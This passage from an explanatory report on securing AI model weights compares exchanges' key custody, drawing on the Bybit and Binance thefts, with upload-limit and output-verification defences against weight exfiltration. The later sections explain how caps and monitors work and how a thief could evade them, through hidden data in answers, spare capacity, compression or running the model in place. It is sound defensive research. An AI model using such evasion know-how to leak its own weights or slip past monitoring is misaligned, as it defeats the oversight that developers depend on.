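*s* = *r* + *ek*

The hash function turns its inputs into a number that changes completely if any of them changes. The 64-byte signature consists of *R* and *s*. Anyone can check it by testing whether *sG* = *R* + *eK*, which is true only if the signer had *k* and nobody has altered the transaction since. The signature does not reveal *k*, because *s* combines it with *r*, which the wallet keeps secret. A wallet can therefore safely sign millions of transactions with the same key. But a valid signature does not prove that anyone at the exchange wanted the transaction, and the thieves who stole from Bybit and Binance exploited this.

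### Signing offline

A hot wallet signs withdrawals automatically, within seconds. Its key is stored on an online server or in a hardware security module, the kind of device on which RAND modeled its proposed container for weights. The module signs whatever an authorized program sends it, unless it enforces rules about amounts and recipients.

To send coins from a cold wallet, an employee prepares the transaction on an online computer and carries it to an offline device, for example as a QR code. The device displays the recipient and the amount. If they are correct, the employee approves the transaction, the device signs it, and the employee carries the signature back to the online computer, which sends the signed transaction to the blockchain. Depositing coins is much simpler because it requires only the wallet's address. Similarly, with public-key encryption, adding a checkpoint to a vault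 requires only the vault's public key.

Large cold wallets usually need more than one person's approval. In a multi-signature wallet, several people each have a complete key, and the blockchain moves the coins only if enough of them sign, such as three out of five. Another method splits a single key. For example, three devices can hold numbers that add up to the key. Each uses its number to calculate part of a signature, and the three parts add up to a valid one. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, uses a method of this kind for coins in offline facilities, so the full key never exists in one place, according to 品傳媒's *Coinbase稱逾99%客戶資產存冷錢包 幣安駭案後強調未受波及* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on how exchanges responded to the Binance theft.

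Cold storage does not help if a thief can guess the key. Coldcard devices, which many bitcoin owners use as cold wallets, began generating predictable recovery phrases after a software update in 2021. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which the owner can regenerate the keys. Fortune (2026) reported that attackers reproduced the phrase generation on their own computers, tried many phrases and emptied the wallets that matched, without touching the devices. A checkpoint vault has the same weakness if its keys are not properly random. In one respect the vault would be worse off, because a bitcoin owner who hears of the flaw in time can move the coins to a new key, while a developer cannot re-encrypt a copy that a thief has already taken.

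### Refilling the hot wallet

When withdrawals run down the hot wallet, staff refill it from cold storage. A smaller hot wallet puts less money at risk online but needs refilling more often, and every refill gives someone a chance to misdirect the coins in cold storage.

Suppose an exchange has *C* dollars in cold storage, pays out *W* dollars a year from a hot wallet of size *H*, and sends all deposits to cold storage. It then makes about *W*/*H* refills a year. If thieves have a chance *p* per year of emptying the hot wallet, and each refill has a chance *q* of losing everything in cold storage, the expected yearly loss is:

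*pH* + *q*(*W*/*H*)*C*

The table uses made-up numbers: $10 billion in cold storage, $20 billion a year in payouts, a 5 percent yearly risk to the hot wallet and a 1 in 100,000 risk per refill.

| Size of hot wallet | Refills per year | Expected loss from hot wallet | Expected loss from refills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 200 | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $200 million | 100 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
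| $500 million | 40 | $25 million | $4 million | $29 million |

The middle option is best here, so making the hot wallet as small as possible can increase the expected loss. The exchange can do better than all three options by dividing its cold storage among ten wallets with separate keys. It could then lose only a tenth as much in one bad refill, and the smallest hot wallet would become the best choice, with an expected loss of $7 million.

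### Legal minimums

Some governments require exchanges to keep a minimum share of customers' coins offline. South Korea requires 80 percent. Japan set its minimum at 95 percent in 2020 and also requires exchanges to own coins of the same kind and amount as any customer coins they keep online, so that they can repay customers after a theft. Hong Kong's 2023 guidelines for licensed platforms set the minimum at 98 percent.

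Many exchanges keep more crypto offline than the rules require. In South Korea, Upbit kept about 99 percent offline at the end of September 2026, Bithumb about 95 percent and Coinone about 85 percent, according to regulatory figures that 品傳媒 reprinted. Coinbase says it keeps more than 99 percent offline. Cold wallets held 92.8 percent of all the bitcoin that analysts could identify as exchange reserves in late 2026, up from about 36 percent in early 2020, according to EconoTimes' *92.80% of Identified Exchange Bitcoin (BTC) Reserves Are Held in Cold Wallets* (2026).

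Requiring exchanges to keep a minimum share of assets in cold storage limits hot-wallet losses only in proportion to the size of the exchange. An exchange with $126 billion could follow Japan's 95 percent rule and still have $6.3 billion online, about as much as Binance lost. The requirement also doesn't make it safer to refill hot wallets from cold storage.

### Bybit: several people approved a false transaction

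On February 21, 2025, Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from a cold wallet that held ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The wallet required several signatures, and the chief executive was one of the signers. The signers used wallet software from an outside supplier, Safe, and its web page showed an ordinary transfer to the correct address. But their signing devices received a different transaction, which replaced the program that controlled the wallet. Once they had signed it, the thieves could take everything in the wallet.

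Forensic investigators hired by Bybit traced the false display to altered code on Safe's website. The code acted only on transactions from certain wallets, including Bybit's, and the thieves removed it two minutes after the false transaction went through. The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe said the thieves had got in through one of its developers' computers.

The offline keys and the multi-signature rule both worked as designed, but the signers could not see what they were really signing. Their signing devices could not display such a complicated transaction in a readable form, so they all relied on the same web page. Because that page could mislead all of them at once, their several approvals amounted to little more than one check. If three signers each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a false transaction, all three would miss it only once in a thousand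 times.

Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft (Reuters, *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025). TechRepublic's *$1.5B Bybit Hack is Linked to North Korea, FBI Says* (2025) described it as possibly the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

A smaller theft in Japan had followed a similar course nine months earlier. According to American and Japanese officials quoted by The Record, North Korean attackers broke into a wallet software company and through it reached its customer DMM, an exchange. They then probably manipulated a DMM employee's genuine transaction request, and the exchange lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $308 million at the time. At both exchanges, the attackers came in through a supplier and waited for staff to start a transfer.

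### Binance: the signing service accepted unapproved requests

The attack on Binance took about five months. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarized the company's report of November 3, 2026. In June, an engineer on the team that ran the wallets downloaded a tampered version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and got him to use his work computer to run a coding test containing malware. On October 20, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, and his computer held a credential for deploying new programs on Binance's servers.

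On October 29, the attackers used that credential to deploy their own program and ran a script against the wallet-signing service, which signs the hot wallets' transactions. Within four minutes, five hot wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP. Hot wallets for Solana and Optimism also sent coins to the attackers. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that 18,270 bitcoin were also stolen, worth roughly $1.4 billion at that week's price. All the wallets Muncaster identifies are hot wallets.

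The attackers do not seem to have had the private keys. In its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance reported no evidence that any had leaked. According to EconoTimes, the transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process. The signing service apparently accepted requests from any program running in the right place, without checking whether a customer had asked for the withdrawal or anyone had approved it. If so, an engineer who was allowed to deploy software there could also spend the coins.

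Stopping the theft was also difficult. The unauthorized withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). One reason may be that the attackers had also created spending permissions on the Ethereum blockchain itself. According to 品傳媒, these remained valid even when Binance suspended withdrawals, so the company had to revoke them separately.

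This account comes mostly from Binance, which has a reason to stress how sophisticated the attackers were. The company plans to invite outside experts to review the findings but has not given a date. Its chief executive said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so some details may never come out (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

The FBI also attributed this theft to North Korea, which denies it. Greig cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that suspected North Korean attacks have cost the cryptocurrency industry more than $13 billion since 2021. On RAND's scale, these attackers probably fall between OC3 and OC4, and AI developers would have to expect opponents at least as capable.

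### How weights differ from keys

The 1 TB model is about 31 billion times the size of a 32-byte key. At the average rate allowed by RAND's example cap for SL4, sending out the model would take 20 years, while sending out the key would take a fiftieth of a second. So limits on outgoing data are useless for protecting keys, and exchanges limit the value of withdrawals instead. For weights, a data limit can be one of the strongest protections.

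A key is easier to protect during use than model weights are. A chip the size of a fingernail can store the key and sign with it, releasing only the signature. The 1 TB model has to be loaded into the memory of at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each to run, and many more in a large service. Each of those machines, and the software that loads the weights onto them, is another place where a thief could copy the weights. Researchers have found ways to run a neural network across several machines without revealing the weights to any of them, similar to signing with a split key, but these methods have been far too slow for models of this size.

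Misusing a wallet's key does far more damage than misusing a model's interface. A single signature can empty a wallet, while an intruder who sends unauthorized requests to a model gets only its answers and would still have to copy the weights to run it elsewhere. If attackers had deceived an AI developer's inference service as they deceived Binance's signing service, they would have gained only some free computing. Deceiving the system that deploys software to the machines holding the weights would have been much more useful to them, because a program running there could read the weight files directly.

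Coins are also easier to keep offline than a model because they keep their value there, while a model brings in money only when it runs. Because coins are divisible, an exchange that keeps 5 percent of them online can lose only that 5 percent through its hot wallets. A developer that keeps 95 of 100 copies of a model offline can still lose the whole model through any one of the other five.

A theft of coins is obvious almost at once because the coins are gone and the blockchain is public. Greig reported that the US Secret Service said it had worked with the industry to freeze stolen coins within minutes of the attack. By November 3, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance replaced nearly all the missing coins from its own treasury and two insurance funds (Claims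 Journal, 2026, *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist*), and customers had to wait almost two days to withdraw money.

A developer whose weights had been copied would still have the originals and might not notice the theft. The attackers controlled the computers of two Binance wallet engineers for nine days before the theft, and the missing coins exposed them. If they had instead copied a file and erased their traces, they might have remained undetected. Even a developer that discovered the theft could not freeze the copy, and no reserve fund could make the model secret again. Developers therefore have more reason than exchanges to invest in prevention and in records of every program and person that reads the weights.

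### What developers can learn from exchanges

The comparison works best for the key that opens a checkpoint vault. Encryption lets the developer guard a 32-byte key instead of a 14 TB checkpoint, and exchanges have long experience guarding such keys. For example, the developer can split the vault's private key among several devices and use it without reassembling it. Each device does its part of the decryption separately, as in 品傳媒's account of Coinbase's split keys, so no computer ever holds the whole key.

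Bybit's loss shows that offline storage is most at risk when staff take something out. To see reliably what they are approving, each person who approves a withdrawal from a vault could have a small device that displays the checkpoint's name, size and destination in plain words. The device should read these from the request itself, not from a web page. At least one device should run software from a different supplier, so that a single tampered update cannot deceive every approver. The devices could also encrypt the checkpoint's key for the destination machines, using a list of approved machines that staff keep offline. A thief who changed the destination in transit would then be unable to open the file.

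Binance's loss suggests that developers should treat permission to deploy software on machines that hold weights as permission to copy the weights, and require the same approvals for both. RAND's 24-hour wait for changes at SL4 might have helped, because the attackers deployed their program at most three hours before the first coins left, and a day's delay might have given someone time to question its purpose. The wait would have to apply to every route by which new software can reach the machines that hold weights, including emergency fixes, or an attacker would use the fastest one.

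Laptops will probably remain a weak point. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without interfering with work. Engineers at AI developers also look for new jobs, download tools and use internal AI systems that can reach their colleagues' computers. AI developers would be safer assuming that an attacker will control a few of those laptops at any given time, and making sure that no laptop holds a credential that alone gives access to the weights.

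Unlike with coins, moving a larger percentage of weight copies offline achieves little, but a developer can reduce the number of separate sites that hold a model. If thieves had an independent 1 percent chance per year of stealing it from each site, they would have a 9.6 percent chance overall with ten sites and about a 3 percent chance with three. The developer can also take older models offline when few customers still use them. Using fewer sites means slower service in some regions and less spare capacity when a site fails, problems that an exchange with a small hot wallet does not have.

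## Limiting how much data can leave: the upload-limit proposal

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes limiting how much data can leave the servers that answer customers. Model weights are so much larger than text that a developer might be able to set the limit high enough for every answer but too low for anyone to copy the weights in a useful amount of time. Such a limit can greatly delay the theft of a terabyte of data, but it cannot protect something as small as a 32-byte key. It would hold even if attackers controlled every server in the data center, as long as they could not change the equipment that enforces it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since adopted limits of this kind.

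### How long a cap delays a thief

The minimum time for a theft over the network, in days, is:

*T* = *cM* / (*fB*)

Here *M* is the size of the weights, *c* is the fraction left after the thief compresses them, *B* is the daily cap on outgoing data, and *f* is the share of that cap the thief can use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and adds a fixed daily chance *p* that the developer detects the theft, so the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

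Suppose the 1 TB model runs on a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, and the cap is also 1 TB a day. A thief who took over the whole channel would need one day to send out the full file, or about five hours for a 200 GB compressed copy. With only 1 percent of the channel, the thief would need 100 days for the full file or 20 days for the compressed copy. If the developer had a 2 percent chance per day of noticing the slower theft, the thief would have a 13 percent chance of getting the full file out undetected and a 67 percent chance with the compressed copy.

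RAND's example cap for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights per year, or 50 GB a year for this model. The service sends out 365 TB a year, about 7,300 times as much. A developer that wants to cap a public service therefore has to send out much less data or accept a cap under which all the weights could leave in far less than the 20 years RAND's cap would require.

### How much text a service sends out

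The figure of 1 TB a day comes from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, who estimated it for OpenAI. They started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They assumed that half of these were output and the rest prompts, that a token takes up two bytes, and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. (A token takes up about four bytes as ordinary text, but only about two as a number that stands for its place in the model's vocabulary.)

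These assumptions actually give 4 TB a day. The lower figure comes from an arithmetic error, because a trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 TB, not 500 GB. But output probably accounts for less than half of the tokens. A reader who replied to Rinberg and colleagues used OpenRouter's figures to put the share at about a tenth, which brings the estimate back down to 0.8 TB.

Newer figures are higher. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's model APIs, which let other software use its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. The new rate comes to 46 trillion tokens a day. If a tenth of them are output, Google sends out about 9 TB of text a day through its APIs.

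That total covers all of Google's models, but a cap has to protect each one separately. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that one model, Gemini 4 Neon, had processed 100 trillion API tokens by December 4, 16 days after its launch. On the same assumptions, Neon sent out about 1.25 TB of text a day, so 1 TB a day is realistic for one popular model.

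Traffic also grows faster than model size. OpenRouter's volume reached 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). If a service's traffic quadruples in a year, as Google's did, while its weights stay the same size, an upload cap that rises in proportion to traffic will delay a thief only a quarter as long.

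### Tokens and parameters

Greenblatt expected much better numbers for a developer's most powerful model. A developer that spent far more computing power on running a model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. He therefore thought the model would process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in its lifetime as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer gets the most from a training budget with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which do not have to leave the data center, Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens it sends out might be roughly similar to its number of parameters.

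The 1 TB model has one trillion parameters, so the rule gives 20 trillion training tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one in use, so a developer that used equal computation for both would process 60 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. If a tenth of these were output tokens, they would take up 12 TB, or 1.2 TB after tenfold compression. Over six months, that is less than 7 GB a day. At that rate, a thief with complete control of the servers would need five months to send out the full file, and by then the developer might be about to replace the model.

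Neon's traffic shows how far a popular model can depart from this. If Neon had one trillion parameters, it would have passed the lifetime total of 60 trillion tokens in about ten days. Greenblatt foresaw part of the problem. Developers train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run, then use them to generate enormous amounts of text. He expected a cap to protect these models less well. A cap should work better for a large, expensive model with fewer users, or for a mixture of experts, which has more parameters for the same amount of computation.

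Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-6, which was then two generations away. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up about 1 TB after compression and that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, so GPT-6's weights would take up 100 TB. He then imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token after compression, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. As a check, he extrapolated from OpenAI's reported output of 100 billion words a day in early 2024 and got 200 trillion tokens in six months, a quarter of the number in the books.

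The conclusion depends on the weights growing a hundredfold. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 each take up less than 1.5 TB. The same books would be ten times the size of a 1 TB model's weights.

Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data center's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without that guarantee. Both figures were guesses, and he said he was not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject.

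After OpenAI released its o1 and o3 reasoning models, Greenblatt found the strategy somewhat less compelling, because developers had begun to favor smaller models that do more computation for each answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 100 GB, which a thief could copy in a tenth of the time needed for 1 TB. But users usually don't need to receive the model's reasoning. If a model wrote nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer and sent only the answer, it would send 90 percent less text.

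### Compressing the answers

A developer can lower the cap without turning customers away if it compresses the answers. Ordinary compression programs such as gzip reduce most text to about a third of its size. Language models can do better because they predict each next token, and a method called arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model gave a higher probability. A token with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, which is one bit at 50 percent and about a tenth of a bit at 93 percent. Without predictions, picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

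The receiver needs the same model to decode the message, so Greenblatt divides the service in two. An inner data center holds the protected model, and an outer one holds a weaker model and has ordinary internet connections. The outer data center receives each prompt and passes it inward with an ID number. The protected model writes the answer, a second copy of the weaker model encodes it there, and only the encoded answer and the ID number come out. The outer data center then decodes the answer and sends it to the user. Greenblatt explained in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that the weaker model has to be one the developer can accept losing, because the outer data center sends large amounts of data to the internet.

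Users also expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Sending each token separately would waste most of the channel's capacity, because an ordinary internet packet carries at least 40 bytes of addressing and control data. Greenblatt suggests sending ten tokens at a time for a batch of 128 users, in a custom format with an ID of one or two bytes.

Some output never has to leave the inner data center, such as the rejected answers when the model writes several and picks the best. Staff may be among the heaviest users, and one commenter pointed out that they might download server logs or the results of large automated tests. Greenblatt proposes having staff work on machines next to the inner data center, with a separate upload limit for those machines.

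Fabien Roger tested the compression for Greenblatt using Pythia, a family of small open models. He fine-tuned one model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and then fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model's predictions made it possible to encode new answers from the larger one in less than one bit per token. The results improved when both models were bigger, but 0.1 bits per token seemed unachievable without further measures, such as training the larger model to write more predictably. The larger model always chose its most likely next token, which made its answers easier to compress.

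Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, got more modest results on real chatbot conversations. Encoding with Mistral-7B, a small open model, reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size. They then trained ten small add-ons for the model, each on a different topic, and the right add-on reduced the text to 9 percent. In practice, a program would have to choose the add-on from the prompt alone. The one they tested chose correctly only 55 percent of the time, but the text still shrank to 10 percent because the wrong add-ons helped too. That is about 1.7 bits per token, 17 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. The two copies of the weaker model must also make identical predictions, and small rounding differences between machines can prevent this.

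Rewriting the answer more briefly saves more space. The researchers had Opus, a large Anthropic model, solve competition math problems and then restate its solutions as briefly as possible. The short versions were about a quarter as long but harder to predict, so the encoded size fell by only about half, from 7.3 to 3.9 percent of the original. Shortened answers might suit a customer who wants only a result, but not one who asked for a detailed explanation.

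### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method that sends only ten bits per problem. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, tries to solve a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items. Opus answers the questions, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers need to leave the inner data center, because a copy of Haiku there can generate the same questions. Opus's solution to a competition math problem averages about 18,000 bits, so ten bits are about 0.06 percent of that.

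The researchers suggest building a gateway on this principle. The most capable model would send out only yes-or-no answers, under a very strict cap, and a smaller model outside would write the text that users read. A developer could add more layers, with a tighter cap around each more capable model. They concede that extra layers may add nothing if all models above a certain size are extremely dangerous, because each would need the strictest cap.

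In the tests, Haiku gained little from Opus's answers. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent with the method on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But it did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On grade-school math, it solved 19 percent of these problems alone and 23 percent with Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it solved 6.5 percent alone and 7.9 percent with Opus. Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. The researchers also let Opus consult the correct solution while it answered, which a real service could not do.

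A customer who paid for Opus would therefore often get a wrong answer from Haiku. Rinberg and colleagues do not consider the method ready for use and would fall back on rewriting or ordinary encoding whenever it fails. The fallback would then account for nearly all the traffic. For example, if ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the other half shrank to 10 percent of their original size, the average would be about 5 percent.

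The table gives Rinberg and colleagues' estimates of the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model from a service that produces 1 TB of text a day, if the developer lowers the cap as far as each method allows. The last column applies the same caps to a 200 GB compressed copy.

| How the service sends its answers | Size after compression | Minimum time for 1 TB | Minimum time for a 200 GB compressed copy |
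|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100 percent | 1 day | 5 hours |
| Encoded with a small model | About 20 percent | 5 days | 1 day |
| Encoded with a small model and topic add-ons | About 10 percent | 10 days | 2 days |
| Rewritten briefly, then encoded | About 5 percent | 20 days | 4 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 0.4 percent or less | 250 days | 50 days |

For a popular public model, ten days is probably the longest an upload limit could make stealing the weights take today without changing the model's answers. That gives a security team time to act on an alert, but it does not help if nobody notices the theft.

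A cap is much more effective for a model with few users. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 100 answers of a thousand tokens a day. A day's answers take up 2 GB, or 200 MB after tenfold compression. At that rate, the full file would take almost 14 years to get out and the compressed copy almost three. Greenblatt's stronger claim is still plausible in this case.

Upload limits protect small files least. Rinberg and colleagues consider a company that runs a public model on its own servers with a private 100 MB add-on. If the servers send out 1 GB a day, a thief could take the add-on in 2.4 hours, or in one day if the company compressed its outgoing traffic tenfold.

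### Enforcing the cap in hardware

Like RAND at SL4, Greenblatt would enforce the cap with a slow outgoing cable rather than with software. He describes a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for staff, electricity and data cables. Splitters on the optical fiber would send copies of the signal to several independent counters, each with its own display and no internet connection. The developer could have some counters made by a completely different process, in case the usual hardware contains a backdoor. Prompts and software updates could come in over separate one-way fibers, so they would not require a fast outgoing line. The design would also have to prevent a thief from hiding data in the timing of messages, which a byte count would not detect.

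In the comments on the proposal, Greenblatt suggests adding a very simple device, perhaps one without an operating system, as the only connection to the outside. It would be much like the one RAND requires at SL4. He notes that attackers could still send coded instructions through it to a server they had tampered with before delivery.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a working prototype of a bandwidth limit built for another purpose. Limiting the traffic between a company's machines was meant to let the company prove to outsiders that it was not training a large model. On two machines with four GPUs in total, training produced 2 to 3 GB of traffic per second, and answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes. A cap of 1 MB per second therefore separated the two easily.

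Their prototype also shows why software is not enough. It ran on the machines it was supposed to monitor, and they concluded that an average developer could easily make it report false figures. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an alert could miss a short burst, although a hard limit on the line's speed would not have this weakness. They point to a separate prototype by Amodo that moves the limit from the main processors to dedicated network processors.

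Loading a model onto the machines broke the 1 MB limit as well. This matters less for a cap meant to prevent theft, which applies only to outgoing data. But a data center that had to send the weights to another site would need an exception. Greenblatt would rather have staff physically carry the weights there under guard, which also avoids creating a fast outgoing connection that a thief could use later.

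### One cap or several

A developer with ten data centers can cap each one separately. If each cap is 100 GB a day, a thief needs ten days to copy the 1 TB model from one data center, but only one day if they copy a different part from each of the ten. Separate caps therefore help most when the data centers don't share administrators or a system for installing software, since otherwise a single break-in may give the thief access to all of them.

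The reader who estimated Google's traffic for Rinberg and colleagues also divided total output by the number of data centers. The reader started with 7 TB of output a day in mid-2025, guessed that Google had ten data centers, and got 700 GB a day for each. Allowing for growth since then, the reader suggested 1 to 10 TB per data center per day, for models that take up 1 to 10 TB. At those rates, a thief in one data center would still need about a day to send out a model if the developer did not compress its output.

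A cap can also cover a single rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, generate at most about 1.4 MB of text per second, or about 120 GB a day. At that rate, a thief confined to one such rack would need about eight days to send out 1 TB, or 80 days if the developer compressed the rack's output tenfold and lowered the cap to match. But small caps leave less room for shifting traffic. When one data center fails, the others have to take over its users, and caps sized for their normal traffic would block some of the answers.

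### Traffic peaks, images and video

Even without failures, traffic varies over the day, and the cap has to leave room for the peaks. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity. If customers use 1 TB a day and the cap allows 1.5 TB, the thief can send 500 GB a day without delaying any answers. This avoids the problem one reader raised with the one-day estimate, that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. At 500 GB a day, the full file would take two days and the compressed copy about ten hours.

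Developers can reduce the spare capacity with a standard method called a token bucket (unrelated to language-model tokens). An allowance builds up at a steady rate *r*, to a maximum of *b*, and every byte that leaves uses up some of it. The most that can leave in any period *t* is therefore *b* + *rt*. With *r* at 1.1 TB a day and *b* at 100 GB, short peaks in traffic still get through, but over several days a thief can take only about 100 GB a day, so stealing the full file would take about nine days.

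Images are a bigger problem because they take up much more space than text. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated one image every two seconds, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. That suggests about 1.4 MB per image, as much data as 350 answers of a thousand tokens each. Half an hour of speech at 64 kilobits per second takes up 14 MB. Compression with a weaker language model does not help with images or speech. If the developer uses a separate model for images, it can run that model on other servers with a looser cap, and the text model only has to send those servers a short description. A single model that produces text, images and sound would need a much higher cap.

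### Many small leaks

A thief could also hide a small piece of the model in each of many ordinary answers. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal calculated how long this would take for a 0.64 TB model if each session leaked 128 bytes. The theft would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or five and a half months at 1 billion. At 1 billion sessions a month, stealing the 1 TB model would take about eight months for the full file and less than two for the compressed copy.

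Small leaks cannot get around the cap, because they count toward the same total. In a plain-text answer of a thousand tokens, 128 bytes is about 3 percent, so *f* in the formula would be 0.03. Greenblatt thought a thief would struggle to use much more than a small share, because users notice when answers become strange or worse, and the developer can check them for hidden data.

He also suggests regularly changing the stored weights in ways that do not affect the model's answers. For example, a developer can shuffle the neurons in a layer, as long as it rearranges their connections to match. Pieces that a thief copied before and after a shuffle would not fit together. The thief would have to undo each shuffle inside the data center without anyone noticing, or send out much more data.

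However, Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress stolen weights far more than developers had assumed. A developer that bases its upload limit on the size of the weights file should therefore leave a large margin.

### Theft by hand and misuse in place

To stop people from carrying drives out, Greenblatt would have guards search and scan everyone who leaves the building, and have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He admits that this would not catch every device, and considers the possibility of a small robot, hidden in the building during construction, that later drills its way out with the data. But he thinks forcing thieves into such methods would be a big win. A remote attacker who fails can try again from another country, while a person with a stolen drive has to get past the guards and risks arrest.

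Attackers who control the servers may not need to take the weights, since they can run the model where it is. The cap hardly restricts this, because 1 GB can hold 250,000 plain-text answers of a thousand tokens each. The attackers could also use the developer's GPUs to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that instead. Greenblatt thought the training would be hard to hide, because it would occupy many GPUs for a long time. Running the original model is easier to hide, but the attackers lose access as soon as the developer finds them and shuts them out, whereas they could keep using a stolen copy indefinitely.

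## Checking model outputs for hidden data

A thief could smuggle out a model inside ordinary answers faster if a larger share of the outgoing text can carry stolen data. This share is *f* in the upload-limit formula. In November 2025, Roy Rinberg and four colleagues proposed a way to make *f* very small. A separate, trusted server recomputes some of the answers and looks for tokens that an honest server would not have produced.

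### Recomputing an answer from its seed

For each new token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server then picks one at random, favoring high scores. The randomness comes from a seed, a number from which a program can generate the same series of random-looking numbers again. In one common method, the server uses the seed to generate a number *g*ᵢ for each token *i* and picks the token with the largest total:

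ℓᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit and *T* is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token.

In the proposed system, the gateway between the servers and the customers records every prompt, answer and seed. The verification server picks some of these records at random and runs each prompt and its recorded answer through the model together, which gives the logits at every position in one pass. It doesn't generate a new answer to compare with the recorded one, because a single different token would make the rest of the two texts diverge. At each position, the server works out which token the seed should have selected and compares it with the one the customer received. If they differ, it measures the gap between the two tokens' totals. Rounding can explain a small gap but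 not a large one.

### Why honest servers disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU's order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests it is processing together. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert, which makes the difference larger.

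A companion paper, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), found that more than 98 percent of tokens still matched exactly when both servers used the same seed. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. Rinberg's team also sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the answers, all those that had been identical so far continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8 percent for a small Llama model run on the team's own machines, which suggests that much of the variation comes from busy shared servers.

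### From leftover freedom to a limit

Rinberg et al. calculated an upper limit on how much data a thief could hide in a model's answer, whatever method the thief used. At each position *t*, the verification server accepts any token in the set *A*ₜ, which contains the tokens that rounding could explain. A thief who sends only accepted tokens can convey at most log₂|*A*ₜ| bits at that position, which is zero if the set has one token and one bit if it has two. Adding this up over all positions gives the limit for the whole answer.

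The gap test alone gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible score, so the team added a second test. A token that fails the gap test counts as "suspicious" if its logit was among the highest (the top eight, for example) and as "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff of eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits of hidden data, because the thief has only eight tokens to choose from. A dangerous token can carry about 17 bits, because it could be any of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

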